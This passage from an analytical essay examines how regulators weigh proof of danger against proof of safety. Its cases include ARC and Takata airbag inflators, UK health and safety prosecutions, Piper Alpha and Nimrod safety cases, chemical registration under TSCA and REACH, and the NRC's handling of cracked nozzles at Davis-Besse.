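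In a case before the same court about a carburettor that could cause engine fires, GM argued that few further injuries were likely. The court replied that the law's purpose was to prevent serious injuries from established defects, and that even an "exceedingly small" number of injuries could be unreasonable when the danger was a sudden fire. Drivers had escaped earlier fires through luck and quick reactions, so their escapes were no reason to expect that the next driver would escape too.

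These rulings let the government act before anyone was injured, but they relied on parts that had already failed. In *United States v. General Motors (X-Car Lockup)* (1988), the government alleged that the brakes of GM's X-cars made the rear wheels lock and the cars skid, and it lost. The D.C. Circuit contrasted the government's circumstantial evidence with the broken wheels and steering arms in the earlier cases. A sound car can also skid, so a skid is weaker evidence of a defect than a broken steering arm. The presumption of a defect is therefore little help to a regulator facing a hazard that has not yet produced a recognisable failure.

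### Bacteria in a cooling tower

Legionella bacteria grow in warm water, and people can catch legionnaires' disease, a severe form of pneumonia, by inhaling contaminated droplets. In 1989 the authorities charged the Science Museum in London after an inspection of its water cooling plant, a minister told Parliament (Hansard, 1989). Inspectors had found the bacteria in cooling towers on one of its buildings, but no one was known to have caught the disease.

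The Health and Safety at Work Act requires employers to ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, that their work does not expose the public to risks to health or safety. The museum argued that prosecutors had to prove there was actual danger, meaning bacteria in the air that people could inhale. The Court of Appeal disagreed in March 1993. XpertHR's *Risk involves no actual danger* explains that the court took "risk" to mean the possibility of danger, because the museum's narrower meaning would have severely weakened the Act.

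This reading has a strong practical justification. Droplets disperse within minutes, so an inspector could seldom prove that a passer-by had inhaled bacteria unless the person became ill. The tower and the bacteria in it are much easier to examine.

But a bare possibility of harm is not always enough. *Regina v Porter* (2008) concerned a headmaster whose school had steps from which a small child jumped and fell. The Court of Appeal quashed his conviction because the risk had to be real, not fanciful. It noted that the playground had many other places to jump from and that there had been no previous accident. Because children used the playground constantly, the lack of accidents was better evidence of safety than a lack of known infections near a cooling tower.

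The size of a risk also affects the penalty. According to the barristers' chambers 2 Hare Court (2019), a judge sentencing the manufacturer Faltec after outbreaks of legionnaires' disease relied on expert evidence that up to 4 in 10,000 people could be expected to die, and found this to be a high risk in an urban area. That is less than half of Stevens's one in a thousand, though the number of people near the site also mattered.

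### Fifty million airbags

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, has spent years trying to decide how these principles apply to airbag inflators designed by ARC Automotive. An inflator fills an airbag with gas in a crash. ARC's process joins the parts by spinning one against another until the heat melts the metal. Loose debris from the weld can block the gas's only exit, and the inflator may then burst and throw metal fragments at the people in the car.

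NHTSA set out its case in a supplemental initial decision (2024). The decision covered about 51 million inflators in 49 million US vehicles. Delphi had made about 11 million of the inflators under licence. Seven inflators had burst in American cars between 2009 and 2023, killing one person and injuring at least seven. Four more had burst abroad, and one of those killed a driver in Canada. Although people had already been hurt, the proposed recall was about millions of inflators that had not yet gone off.

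Responding to an earlier recall request, ARC said that the seven ruptures were "random 'one-off' manufacturing anomalies" and that carmakers had dealt with them by recalling the affected production lots. It also compared the seven ruptures with the total number of inflators. NHTSA compared them with the estimated number that had deployed in crashes, because an inflator cannot burst in this way until it deploys.

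| US ruptures counted | Divided by | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 51 million inflators installed | 1 in 7.3 million |
| 7 | 2.6 million deployments, NHTSA's estimate in 2023 | 1 in 371,429 |
| 7 | 1,349,802 deployments, NHTSA's estimate in 2024 | 1 in 192,829 |
| 5, leaving out two that Fiat Chrysler disputed | 1,349,802 deployments | 1 in 270,000 |

ARC objected that the number of inflators was directly observable while the number of deployments was an estimate. The objection is fair, since NHTSA's revised estimate nearly doubled the rate without any new ruptures. But NHTSA's method is better for judging how well an inflator works, because most of the 51 million inflators have never deployed and so provide no evidence about what would happen if they did. The first rate in the table is closer to an owner's chance of having been hurt so far, which also depends on how often cars crash.

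Seven ruptures give only a rough rate, with a standard 95 percent interval of about 1 in 480,000 deployments to 1 in 94,000. At NHTSA's central estimate, another million deployments would produce about five more ruptures. The makers argued that the expected number of ruptures was too low to be an unreasonable risk. NHTSA cited the carburettor ruling in reply, under which even a negligible number can be an unreasonable risk if the danger is severe enough. The agency added that drivers have no warning and cannot protect themselves.

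Several companies cited a test in which manufacturers collected 918 inflators from salvage yards and set them off without a rupture. By the rule of three, this result rules out only rupture rates above about 1 in 300. If the true rate were 1 in 192,829, the test would have had a 99.5 percent chance of producing no ruptures.

The makers also objected that NHTSA had not identified a single root cause, but under the wheels ruling it did not have to. Some carmakers had recalled ARC inflators after one rupture without knowing the cause. Hyundai pointed out that investigators had agreed on a cause before NHTSA sought a recall of Takata's inflators, but that did not make a known cause a legal requirement.

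Knowing the root cause would, however, help to establish which inflators are dangerous. Five of the seven that burst in the United States came from ARC's plant in Reynosa, Mexico, and three of those were in Chevrolet Traverses. None of the eleven known ruptures worldwide involved a Delphi inflator. If every inflator were equally likely to burst, there would be about an 18 percent chance that none of the seven U.S. ruptures involved one from Delphi. Delphi stopped production in 2004, so its inflators have also had more years to deploy. This is weak evidence that they are safer, but it is a reason to examine them separately.

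NHTSA replied that every plant used the same welding process. In August 2017, ARC began installing cameras to look inside finished inflators, and by March 2023 it had rejected 195,166 of them for debris, from all 20 of its production lines. This is good evidence that the debris was widespread, but weaker evidence of how often inflators rupture, because seven of the salvaged inflators also had debris near the exit and went off normally.

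Some commenters wanted NHTSA to consider the cost of a recall, citing a passage in the wheels ruling about balancing safety against expense. NHTSA answered that the passage concerned parts that wear out, such as tyres and brakes, while manufacturers design inflators never to burst.

In December 2024, after more than nine years of investigation, NHTSA decided it needed to investigate further. It wanted more information about technical differences between the inflators and between the factories that made them (Insurance Journal, 2024). The objection about scope therefore seems to have had some effect. Claims Journal's *US Backs Off Effort to Recall About 50 Million Air Bag Parts* (2024) noted that another long comment period might be necessary before any recall. Drivers had no easy way to find out whether their cars contained the inflators, according to TRT World's *More than 30 million US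 drivers at risk from dangerous airbag blast*.

NHTSA acted much faster against inflators marked DTN60DB, which unknown importers had probably brought into the country illegally. It knew of twelve ruptures, which had killed ten people and severely injured two (NHTSA, 2026). It published its initial decision on 6 April 2026 and ordered a recall on 29 April. This was the agency's first recall order in decades, according to Sidley's *NHTSA Issues the First Defect Recall Order in Decades* (2026), so the ARC investigation had not led to one by then. The legal test was the same in both cases, but the DTN inflators had killed many more people, and the agency did not face objections from a dozen large carmakers.

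### The words of the law and the severity of the harm

How much danger a regulator must show depends first on what its statute asks it to prove.

| Law | Key words | What the state must show |
|---|---|---|
| Clean Air Act, in the lead case | "will endanger" | A risk of harm, which can be less likely if the harm is worse |
| Occupational Safety and Health Act | "safe or healthful employment" | That a significant risk more likely than not exists |
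| Vehicle safety law | "defect" and "unreasonable risk" | For the presumption of a defect, more than a trivial number of failures; few expected injuries are enough if each failure is very dangerous |
| Health and Safety at Work Act | "exposed to risks" | A real possibility of danger |

The more severe the harm, the lower the probability a regulator has to show, as with engine fires and lead. But the regulator still needs evidence of that probability when the statute requires it, which is why OSHA lost even though leukaemia is a very severe harm.

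Suppose the invented pipe has a 1 percent chance of rupturing within ten years, and a rupture would have a 10 percent chance of killing a particular resident. The resident's risk of being killed by a rupture in that decade is one in a thousand. An English prosecutor would probably have enough evidence of risk without calculating that figure. Under the Benzene plurality's approach, a regulator could argue that the risk was significant, but would have to support its estimate. Under the vehicle cases, the regulator would have a much stronger claim if seams of the same make had already split elsewhere.

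## How do rules that make the company show safety work?

Rules that make a company show its technology is safe often produce evidence that a regulator could not have gathered alone. The evidence may still be poor, because the company has little reason to look hard for signs of danger. American, British and European regulators have tried four ways of imposing this burden: a deadline, a reversed burden of proof in court, a written safety case, and a ban on selling anything without data.

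### A deadline for Takata

Takata, a Japanese parts maker, used ammonium nitrate to generate the gas in its airbag inflators. Some inflators burst when the airbags deployed, throwing metal fragments into the car. These ruptures had killed at least 30 people worldwide by November 2020, according to NHTSA (2020).

In 2015 NHTSA and Takata agreed to a consent order, a legally binding settlement. According to *NHTSA Fines Takata Up to $200 Million*, Takata would pay $70 million, and up to $130 million more if it broke the order or the vehicle safety law. It also had to recall its remaining ammonium nitrate inflators on a fixed schedule unless it could prove them safe.

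Takata had until the end of 2018 to show that its inflators without a drying agent were safe, and until the end of 2019 for those with one. NHTSA stated in 2016 that Takata had to demonstrate the safety of the second group "to NHTSA's satisfaction" or recall them. Automotive Fleet reported at the time that no inflator with a drying agent was known to have burst because of ageing (*NHTSA Sets More Deadlines to Accelerate Takata Recalls*). Because Takata had to show safety, NHTSA did not need to build a case from ruptures, which it later tried to do with ARC's inflators.

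The deadline worked well for the first group of inflators. Investigators established why they burst, and in January 2020 TK Global, the successor to the bankrupt Takata, filed the last recall needed to cover every front airbag inflator in the United States that lacked a drying agent (TK Global, 2020).

The second group was harder to judge. Over about ten years, moisture seeps into an inflator from humid air. In a hot car, the moisture and heat enlarge the crystals and pores in the propellant, which swells and becomes less dense. When the airbag goes off, the porous propellant burns too fast, and the pressure may burst the metal casing. The damage requires moisture, heat and time together, so a drying agent should at least slow it.

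TK Global (2019) estimated in its report to the regulator that Takata had made about 56 million inflators with a drying agent for the US market. About 17 million contained the propellant involved in the earlier ruptures, and nearly all the rest contained a newer version with a better binder. The company ran three main kinds of test.

| Test | Result | What remained uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Firing or dissecting more than 28,000 inflators from used cars | The newer propellant had not degraded after eight years or more | How it would behave when older |
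| Heating and cooling inflators, up to 4,000 times in one test | The drying agent and the newer propellant both helped | How many years in a car the cycles represented |
| Measuring propellant with a laser as heat and humidity varied | The newer propellant swelled much less | How to convert swelling into years of safe use |

TK Global then used computer models to estimate how much moisture would reach the propellant and when the propellant would lose enough density for a rupture to be plausible. The worst case was a small car in Miami that stood in full sun and rarely moved. The company ended its forecasts at 30 years, a limit it acknowledged was arbitrary.

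But there was little evidence from real cars to check the forecasts for the later decades. Northrop Grumman, which ran tests for a group of carmakers, noted that field data on the newer inflators covered only about six to ten years after manufacture. At least 20 years of a 30-year forecast therefore depended on the models. Even if TK Global had fired all 28,000 inflators without a rupture, the result would have excluded only rupture rates above about 1 in 9,300, by the rule of three, and only for inflators of the same age as those tested.

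An average can also hide a dangerous group. In tests on one type of inflator without a drying agent, 201 of 3,174 from one small car model burst, or 6.3 percent, while none of 6,058 from a full-size pickup did. Both sets came from the same climate zone. Pooling them gives a rate of 2.2 percent, which is too low for the small car and too high for the pickup. TK Global also found some inflators with faulty seals or missing parts, and could not predict in its forecasts how often such faults would occur or what effects they would have.

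TK Global knew of no government or industry standard for how long an inflator had to remain safe, and it did not judge whether the lifetimes it forecast were acceptable. It still concluded that the inflators did "not currently present an unreasonable risk" from ageing, which is a much weaker claim than saying they would stay safe for as long as people drove the cars.

The carmakers' group, the Independent Testing Coalition, reached a similar conclusion. In October 2019 its director, David Kelly, said that the designs studied showed no predicted harm after 30 years of simulated ageing, except under the most severe conditions (The Truth About Cars, *Another Gigantic Takata Airbag Recall Could Be Incoming*, 2019). But he had earlier told the Senate that the group's final report would make no definitive statement about safety (*Testimony of David Kelly*).

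In May 2020 NHTSA decided not to require automakers to recall 56 million Takata air bag inflators, though Volkswagen agreed to recall 370,000 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *U.S. Will Not Require Automakers to Recall 56M Takata Air Bag Inflators* (2020). NHTSA said that the other inflators posed no safety risk "in the coming years" and that it would keep monitoring them. Safety advocates quoted in Transport Topics' *NHTSA Opts Not to Recall Takata Air Bag Inflators* objected that the agency had relied on industry data without doing its own research. The Center for Auto Safety complained in its *Statement on NHTSA's Decision not to Recall Dessicated Takata Airbags* (2020) that the government had not published the data when it received them.

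The advocates had a point, because carmakers had paid for much of the testing and, with Takata bankrupt, would have had to pay for a recall. That is a good reason to publish the results and have someone independent check them, though it does not make them wrong. The Independent reported that NHTSA later opened another investigation into inflators with a drying agent.

The deadline led to thousands of tests on a product that had not yet failed in this way. The order would have been much more useful if it had also specified the highest acceptable chance of a rupture, the age up to which that limit applied, and who would pay for later tests. TK Global expected its funding to run out in mid-2021.

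### A reversed burden in a British court

Most British employers face no deadline of this kind, but an employer that is prosecuted may have to prove that it took enough care. Under section 40 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*, anyone accused of failing to do what was practicable or reasonably practicable must show that the duty did not require them to do more.

The usual meaning of "reasonably practicable" comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner killed when the unsupported side of an underground roadway collapsed. Lord Justice Asquith said the employer had to compare the risk with the sacrifice, in money, time or trouble, needed to avoid it, and had to do this before any accident. The employer could leave the risk in place only if the sacrifice was grossly disproportionate to it.

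Suppose the invented gas pipe lies under an English town. A test costs £1 million, and a rupture would kill ten people. If the test removes a 10 percent chance of rupture, it saves one life on average. With a life valued at £2 million, the benefit is twice the cost, so the company has to test. If the test removes only a 1 percent chance, the benefit is £200,000 and the cost is five times as high. The company could then argue that the cost is grossly disproportionate, although *Edwards* set no ratio. It would also have to show that the chance is about 1 percent, and forty years without a leak is not enough evidence for that.

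The House of Lords applied section 40 in *R v Chargot (trading as Contract Services) and others* (2008). Shaun Riley was driving a dumper truck on a construction site in 2003 when it tipped over and buried him under its load of soil. Nobody saw the accident, and investigators never established the precise cause, according to CMS's *R v Chargot*. The court held that prosecutors had to prove only a risk of injury arising from a state of affairs at work, not a specific breach by the employer. Once they had done so, the employer had to show that it had done everything reasonably practicable.

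Reversing the burden of proof makes a large difference in a criminal trial. Suppose the court puts the probability that the employer could reasonably have done more at *q*. If prosecutors had to prove this beyond reasonable doubt, they would need *q* above about 95 percent. Under section 40 the employer must prove the opposite on the balance of probabilities, so it loses unless *q* is below 50 percent. When *q* is between 50 and about 95 percent, the employer therefore loses under section 40 but would not lose if prosecutors had the burden.

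Placing the burden of proof on the accused raises a serious question of fairness, because criminal law normally presumes innocence. In 1975 an MP asked for the burden to go back to the prosecution. The minister, Harold Walker, refused, saying that defendants would already have had to consider which precautions were practicable (Hansard's *Health and safety breaches proof*). His answer is persuasive for a company that knows its own equipment, but less so for a small firm that used a machine exactly as the manufacturer advised.

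The courts later disagreed about how heavy the burden was. CMS's *Health and safety prosecutions* describes a Crown Court ruling that the accused needed only enough evidence to raise the issue, which prosecutors would then have to disprove. The Court of Appeal rejected this in *Davies v Health and Safety Executive* in December 2002 and left the burden of persuasion on the accused. *Don't mention rights* (2008) quotes a passage from *Chargot* in which Lord Hope also described section 40 as a reverse burden.

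Elliott and Appleby's *Legislation and proportionality* credits the 1974 Act with much of the fall in deaths at work, from more than 650 a year to fewer than 200, but acknowledges that other social and economic trends may have contributed. Britain closed most of its coal mines and many of its heavy factories in those decades, and section 40 is only one part of a large Act, so the fall is weak evidence of that section's effect.

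The main weakness of section 40 is that an employer does not have to justify its precautions until it is prosecuted. The Science Museum case shows that prosecutors can act before anyone is ill, but in *Chargot* the employer had to justify its precautions only after Riley had died. An employer that does not expect to be prosecuted can put off the comparison that *Edwards* required.

### Safety cases after Piper Alpha

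Some rules require a company to justify its precautions in a safety case before it operates. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. British nuclear operators were already writing safety cases in July 1988, when Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil and gas platform, exploded and 167 people died. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, recommended in 1990 that offshore operators write them too, and regulations made this compulsory in 1992.

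The operator of an offshore installation must prepare a safety case that identifies the hazards that could cause a major accident, assesses the risks, and shows that the operator's controls meet the legal requirements. The safety case must also show that the operator has an adequate management system and arrangements for audits. The regulator, at first the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) alone, must accept the safety case before the installation may operate, and the operator must then keep it up to date. The threat of not being allowed to operate is a much stronger incentive than the possibility of prosecution.

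For the invented pipe, the top claim might be that the seam can safely carry gas at 100 units of pressure for the next ten years. That claim would depend on at least two others: that no flaw in the seam can fail at 115 units today, and that no flaw will grow enough to fail within ten years. A recent test at 125 units would support the first. The second would need measurements of crack growth and a record of pressure changes. An assessor can then ask how an error in the growth rate would affect the top claim.

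It is hard to tell how much offshore safety cases have helped. British waters have had no platform disaster on the scale of Piper Alpha since the regulations, but such disasters are rare. If one came every 20 years on average, the chance of going 33 years without one would still be about 19 percent. Operators also changed their equipment and working practices after 1988, and a count of disasters does not distinguish the effect of those changes from that of the paperwork.

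Safety cases spread to other industries, and some of their problems became clear on the railways. Lord Cullen also led the inquiry into the 1999 train crash at Ladbroke Grove in London. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) recounts evidence from that inquiry that companies relied too much on consultants and wrote safety cases mainly to comply with the rules. A former railway inspector told Lord Cullen that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" instead of checking what was happening in practice. They seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

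### The Nimrod that was "safe anyway"

On 2 September 2006, Royal Air Force Nimrod XV230, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire in the air over Afghanistan. All 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, led the UK government inquiry that produced *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

The fire on Nimrod XV230 most likely began when fuel overflowed during air-to-air refuelling and reached a hot air duct, according to the review's executive summary in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. Manufacturers had created the danger by fitting one duct in about 1969, another in about 1979 and a permanent refuelling system in about 1989. Fuel had leaked on Nimrods in the 1970s and 1980s, and a duct had ruptured on another Nimrod in November 2004. These precursors did not prompt anyone to remove the danger.

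The Ministry of Defence began to require safety cases for military aircraft in September 2002. BAE Systems, the successor to the Nimrod's original manufacturer, did the first two phases of the aircraft's safety case, and the ministry's own Nimrod team did the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. All three had an opportunity to find the fire hazard, which the safety case listed as H73.

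BAE left 40 percent of the hazards "Open" and 30 percent "Unclassified". H73 was among them. At handover meetings in 2004 the company gave the impression that it had finished the job and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained. The ministry's team did not read the reports carefully, and later classified H73 as "Tolerable" on what Haddon-Cave considered an unrealistic basis. QinetiQ signed off BAE's work without reading any of its reports.

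Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. The people assessing its safety started with a strong prior belief that the aircraft was safe and hardly looked for evidence that could change it. The record was also a poor guide to the risk in 2006, because the aircraft were older, the air force was using them more heavily, and refuelling in the air had introduced a new source of fuel near the hot ducts.

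The people who flew and maintained the aircraft might have challenged the assumption. But Haddon-Cave found that nobody at RAF Kinloss, the Nimrods' base, had helped to write the safety case, and very few there knew it existed. Writing it took four years and cost several hundred thousand pounds. BAE accepted full responsibility for failures in applying its own procedures and apologised, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230*.

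Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases, which he called invaluable when used properly. He proposed renaming them "risk cases", to direct attention to managing danger instead of assuming safety. They were to be short, easy to understand and proportionate to the risk. The armed services or their regulator would write them in-house, with a major role for crews and mechanics. For older aircraft, he agreed with John McDermid and Tim Kelly, two specialists at the University of York, that the people writing the case should look for hazards and decide which to fix first. Reconstructing the argument that designers should have written decades earlier would be counterproductive.

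The defence secretary accepted 80 of the review's 84 recommendations (Haddon-Cave, 2009, *Nimrod Review*). One led to the creation of the Military Aviation Authority, an independent regulator. Creating the regulator seems at least as important as renaming safety cases "risk cases", because a company can write either as carelessly as the other. QinetiQ was supposed to provide an independent check in 2004 but provided almost none. Someone needs the time and technical knowledge to challenge the company's argument, and the power to ground the aircraft if the answer is poor.

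### Chemicals already on sale

A regulator can read one platform's safety case closely, but would struggle to do the same for the tens of thousands of industrial chemicals on sale. The US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 let about 62,000 existing substances stay on the market without new tests. Before the EPA could order tests, it generally had to find that a substance might present an unreasonable risk or that many people were exposed to it. The first finding was hard to make without the data the tests would produce.

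Restricting a substance was harder still. The EPA had to show that it presented an unreasonable risk and choose the least burdensome measure that would give adequate protection. In 1989, after about ten years of work, the agency banned most products containing asbestos, a well-known cause of cancer. The Fifth Circuit struck down most of the ban in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991). Although the evidence of the hazard was strong, the court held that the EPA had not met its burden because it had not properly considered less burdensome options or justified the costs.

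In 2016, Congress removed the law's least-burdensome requirement, made it easier for the EPA to order tests, and told the agency to evaluate existing chemicals in order of priority and judge their risk without considering cost. The EPA must also rule on the safety of a new chemical before it goes on sale. But the agency still has to find that a chemical already on the market poses an unreasonable risk before it can restrict it.

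The European Union's REACH regulation, adopted in 2006, requires companies to provide safety data before selling a chemical, under the principle of "no data, no market". A company that makes or imports at least a tonne of a substance a year generally has to register it with the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA). The registration dossier must describe the substance's properties, its hazards and how to use it safely, and larger quantities require more data. Companies had until 2018 to register the last groups of existing substances.

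In practice, a company can register a substance with poor data. The European Chemicals Agency first checks whether the dossier is complete, but not whether the studies are adequate. The substance can then go on sale. Later the agency selects some dossiers for a compliance check and asks for whatever is missing.

By the end of 2017, those checks had covered 1,952 registrations, and ECHA had found important safety information missing in the vast majority, according to the Food Packaging Forum. The missing information was mostly about harm to unborn children, genetic damage, reproduction and long-term effects on aquatic life. The results below also draw on JD Supra's *ECHA Updates Annual Evaluation Statistics and Recommendations to Registrants on Improving Dossiers*; Warmington's *CEFIC has issued its sixth progress report* (2025), which covers a voluntary industry review; and HSE's *Information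 on evaluation activity in 2025 (Article 54 reporting)*, which covers Britain's own version of REACH.

| Check | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| ECHA, 222 dossiers in 2017 | More data requested in 151 cases, or 68 percent | Food Packaging Forum |
| Two German agencies, high-volume chemicals, 2018 | 31 percent had compliant registrations | Food Packaging Forum |
| ECHA, 313 checks in 2024 | 208 decisions requesting more data | JD Supra |
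| Chemical companies, 2,514 dossiers in 2024 | About 73 percent updated or due for an update | Warmington |
| HSE, 13 dossiers for new substances in 2025 | Six draft decisions issued | HSE |

ECHA concentrates on dossiers it suspects have gaps, so its figures exaggerate how bad the average dossier is. The companies' own review has a different bias, since an update may be a minor correction. But selection alone can't easily explain all these results, and the German study supports the view that inadequate data were common.

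Checking is also slow. ChemLinked's *ECHA Updates REACH Evaluation Statistics in 2025* reports that between 2009 and 2025 ECHA checked just over 30 percent of the substances that companies registered before 2019 in quantities of at least 100 tonnes a year. At that pace, checking the rest would take about another 40 years. In 2025 ECHA completed 214 checks covering 196 substances.

REACH still gives the regulator more power than the 1976 American law did, because European officials can demand a study missing from a dossier without first showing that the substance is probably dangerous. The European Commission notes that the quality of dossiers has improved over the last five years, although many substances still await a full evaluation. But a company can earn money from a substance while the regulator looks for gaps in its data. Automatically suspending sales when a company misses a data deadline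 would remove much of the incentive to delay, but factories that depend on the substance would need time to find a substitute.

A requirement for data can easily turn back into an exemption for existing products, as Britain shows. After leaving the EU, it set up its own registration system, with transitional rules that let companies supply the full data later. According to HSE's *Information on evaluation activity in 2024 (Article 54 reporting)*, most dossiers submitted by the end of 2024 contained little data. Many of these substances have fuller dossiers in the EU, but the data belong to the companies, so the British regulator cannot simply use them. It therefore focused its 2025 checks on new substances, while those already on sale continued under the transitional rules.

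## Why do organisations end up asking for proof of danger instead of proof of safety?

Organisations tend to ask for proof of danger when stopping is expensive but is the only way to get decisive evidence. The burden of proof can then shift from showing safety to showing danger without any change in the rules. In November 2001 the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, could have closed the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio because the agency lacked assurance that the reactor was safe. It let the plant keep running, and its Inspector General later concluded that the agency had come to require proof of danger.

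### The shutdown order for Davis-Besse

The lid of the Davis-Besse reactor, called the vessel head, is six inches of carbon steel with a thin stainless steel lining. Sixty-nine tubes called nozzles pass through it and guide the control rods, which can stop the nuclear reaction. The cooling water beneath is under high pressure and contains boric acid, which corrodes carbon steel. If a crack ran all the way around a nozzle, the pressure could throw the nozzle out and let the water escape. The fuel could then melt if the backup systems also failed.

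In early 2001, the operator of the Oconee plant in South Carolina found cracks running partly around some nozzles. That August, the NRC sent a bulletin to every operator of the same type of reactor. Twelve reactors already had cracked nozzles or were highly susceptible to cracking, and the bulletin recommended inspecting them by 31 December. An operator that wanted to wait bore the burden of proof, because it had to explain why its reactor would still meet the safety requirements.

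The NRC's Inspector General, Hubert Bell, reports in *NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse Regarding Damage to the Reactor Vessel Head* (2002) that FirstEnergy, which ran Davis-Besse, wanted to wait until it refuelled the reactor on 30 March 2002. It sent photographs of the head from earlier shutdowns, but they were too poor to support its case. Operators of the six other reactors from the same manufacturer had inspected their nozzles, and all had found cracks. By the formula given earlier for *n* successes in *n* attempts, someone who knew nothing else would put the chance of cracks at Davis-Besse at 7/8, or about 88 percent. FirstEnergy itself estimated that between one and nine nozzles were leaking, and its licence required a shutdown within 30 hours if it identified any such leak.

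NRC staff drafted an order to close the plant by 31 December and keep it closed until FirstEnergy showed "reasonable assurance" that the nozzles were free of defects. The agency's lawyers had no objection. On 21 November the draft went to the commissioners who head the agency.

About six days later, a senior NRC manager asked FirstEnergy's president what the company could do to make the order unnecessary. The company offered to shut down on 16 February, lower the coolant temperature from 605°F to 598°F, keep backup systems available and assign an operator to respond to an accident. The staff discussed the offer on 28 November and voted twice. They first voted on whether to accept the offer or issue the order, and three people chose the order. In the second vote, everyone agreed that a nozzle was unlikely to come out before 16 February and that no significant safety concern ruled out running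 the reactor until then. The three dissenters did not feel strongly enough to file a formal objection, and the NRC dropped the order the next day.

The second vote made FirstEnergy's case much easier. The draft order was about whether the company had given enough assurance of safety, while the second vote was mostly about whether the staff expected an accident. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a review by the investigative arm of Congress, reports that the NRC had estimated that a cracked nozzle would cause a loss of coolant about once in 50 years of operation. That is a chance of about 0.3 percent in seven weeks. An accident was therefore unlikely, but the draft order had called for a stricter standard, an "extremely low probability" of gross failure.

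### The hole in the reactor head

When the plant shut down in February, FirstEnergy found 24 cracks in five nozzles. Nine ran along a nozzle and went through its wall, so they could leak. Only one ran around a nozzle, and it was 1.18 inches long and did not go through the wall.

During repairs in March, workers found a hole in the head beside one of the nozzles. Boric acid had eaten through the full six inches of carbon steel over an area about five inches long and four to five inches wide. Only the stainless steel lining still held back the coolant. GAO notes that this lining was not designed to hold pressure, and that it had bulged slightly and showed signs of cracking.

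The hole did not cause an accident or any problems while the reactor was running, according to the NRC's *Improvements Resulting From Davis-Besse Incident*. The NRC still treated it as a serious safety incident, fined FirstEnergy more than $5 million, and did not let the plant restart until March 2004.

### "Absolute proof of a safety problem"

Bell concluded that the NRC appeared to have informally begun to require "absolute proof of a safety problem" before it would shut a plant, even though federal regulations let it act whenever it lacked reasonable assurance of safety. Many staff members told his investigators they would not take enforcement action without proof of a violation. One senior official said it was hard to build an argument on what you do not know. Another said lawsuits were such a burden that the agency tried to make sure it would win. FirstEnergy's president, however, told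 Bell that a phone call would have been enough for him to close the plant before 31 December if the technical staff had remained unconvinced.

GAO described the problem as a Catch-22, because the NRC wanted proof of a leak before ordering a shutdown but could get that proof only by shutting the plant down. In 28 years the NRC had ordered an operating plant to close only once, in 1987, after finding control room staff asleep at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania. The rarity of such orders is only weak evidence that the NRC demanded too much proof, because plants often shut down under their licence conditions without an order.

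The commissioners rejected Bell's conclusion. Their chairman replied in *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse Regarding Damage to the Reactor Vessel* (Meserve, 2003) that an order based on a lack of assurance did not require absolute proof. The staff would have needed to establish a leak only if they had based the order on a licence violation, which they had not planned to do. The bulletin had allowed operators to justify a later date, and the commissioners thought FirstEnergy had done so. Meserve had no doubt that the NRC would otherwise have issued the order.

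His reply also defended the technical judgement. The expert staff had agreed unanimously that the nozzles posed no significant safety concern during the short delay. The inspection then found cracks of the size and type they had predicted, none of them an immediate hazard. The hole was a different problem that the staff had not known about, and Meserve said that judging their decision by it was "Monday-morning quarterbacking".

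This is a strong defence of the nozzle decision. Seven weeks without an accident would have proved little, but the staff had also predicted the cracks, and the inspection tested that prediction directly. In its reply to GAO, NRC (2004) adds that a shutdown on 31 December would have revealed the same corrosion, so the delay did not create the hole.

The unanimous vote is less persuasive because it came after the question had changed. The commissioners also agreed with Bell that the staff should have documented their reasons earlier and made sure they understood FirstEnergy's promises. The NRC gave the company its written rationale a year late, and it had no record of who attended the meeting on 28 November. The staff thought the operator assigned to accidents would have no other duties, but FirstEnergy meant someone who would also do regular work. Meserve said the misunderstanding did not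 affect the risk assessment, but without a record from the time, an outsider could not check whether the company had met its burden.

### Two readings of one risk estimate

The NRC's risk estimate had two parts. The first was the 1 in 50 chance per year that a cracked nozzle would cause a loss of coolant. The second was FirstEnergy's estimate that such a loss would damage the core about once in 370 times. Multiplying them gives

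0.02 × 0.0027 = 0.000054

or 54 in a million per year. Normally the plant's estimated risk of core damage from all causes was 40 to 66 in a million per year, so the cracks roughly doubled it.

GAO compared this figure with the NRC's guidance on licence changes. The NRC generally refused a change that increased the risk by 10 in a million per year or more. For an increase between 1 and 10 in a million, it would consider the change but required further analysis. The NRC objected that nobody had proposed running the plant for a year. It averaged the extra risk from the seven weeks over the whole year and arrived at 5 in a million.

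| Figure | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 54 in a million per year while the plant runs | 10 in a million per year | More than five times too high, according to GAO |
| 5 in a million, averaged over the year | 10 in a million per year | Acceptable, according to the NRC |
| 5 in a million over seven weeks | 0.5 in a million for relaxing a technical specification | Ten times too high, according to GAO; the NRC calls this limit irrelevant because it applies to brief equipment outages |

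Seven weeks at 54 in a million per year actually gives about 7 in a million, which is still below 10. Waiting until 30 March would have given about 13 in a million. The NRC's method therefore supports the compromise date but not the date FirstEnergy first wanted.

Counting a short exposure as less risky than a long one makes sense, but averaging makes almost any yearly risk look acceptable if the extension is short enough. An operator could ask for several short extensions, and each would pass if the agency assessed it separately. The calculation also leaves out the risk from running with cracks before 31 December.

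The quality of the estimate matters more than the choice between 5 and 54. GAO's consultants, three professors of engineering, criticised the NRC for not calculating the uncertainty, which they thought would have been large enough to make the estimate's value questionable. The estimate also left out corrosion of the head. The NRC's later figure was 6 in 1,000, more than 100 times as high as 54 in a million, though it includes other faults at the plant.

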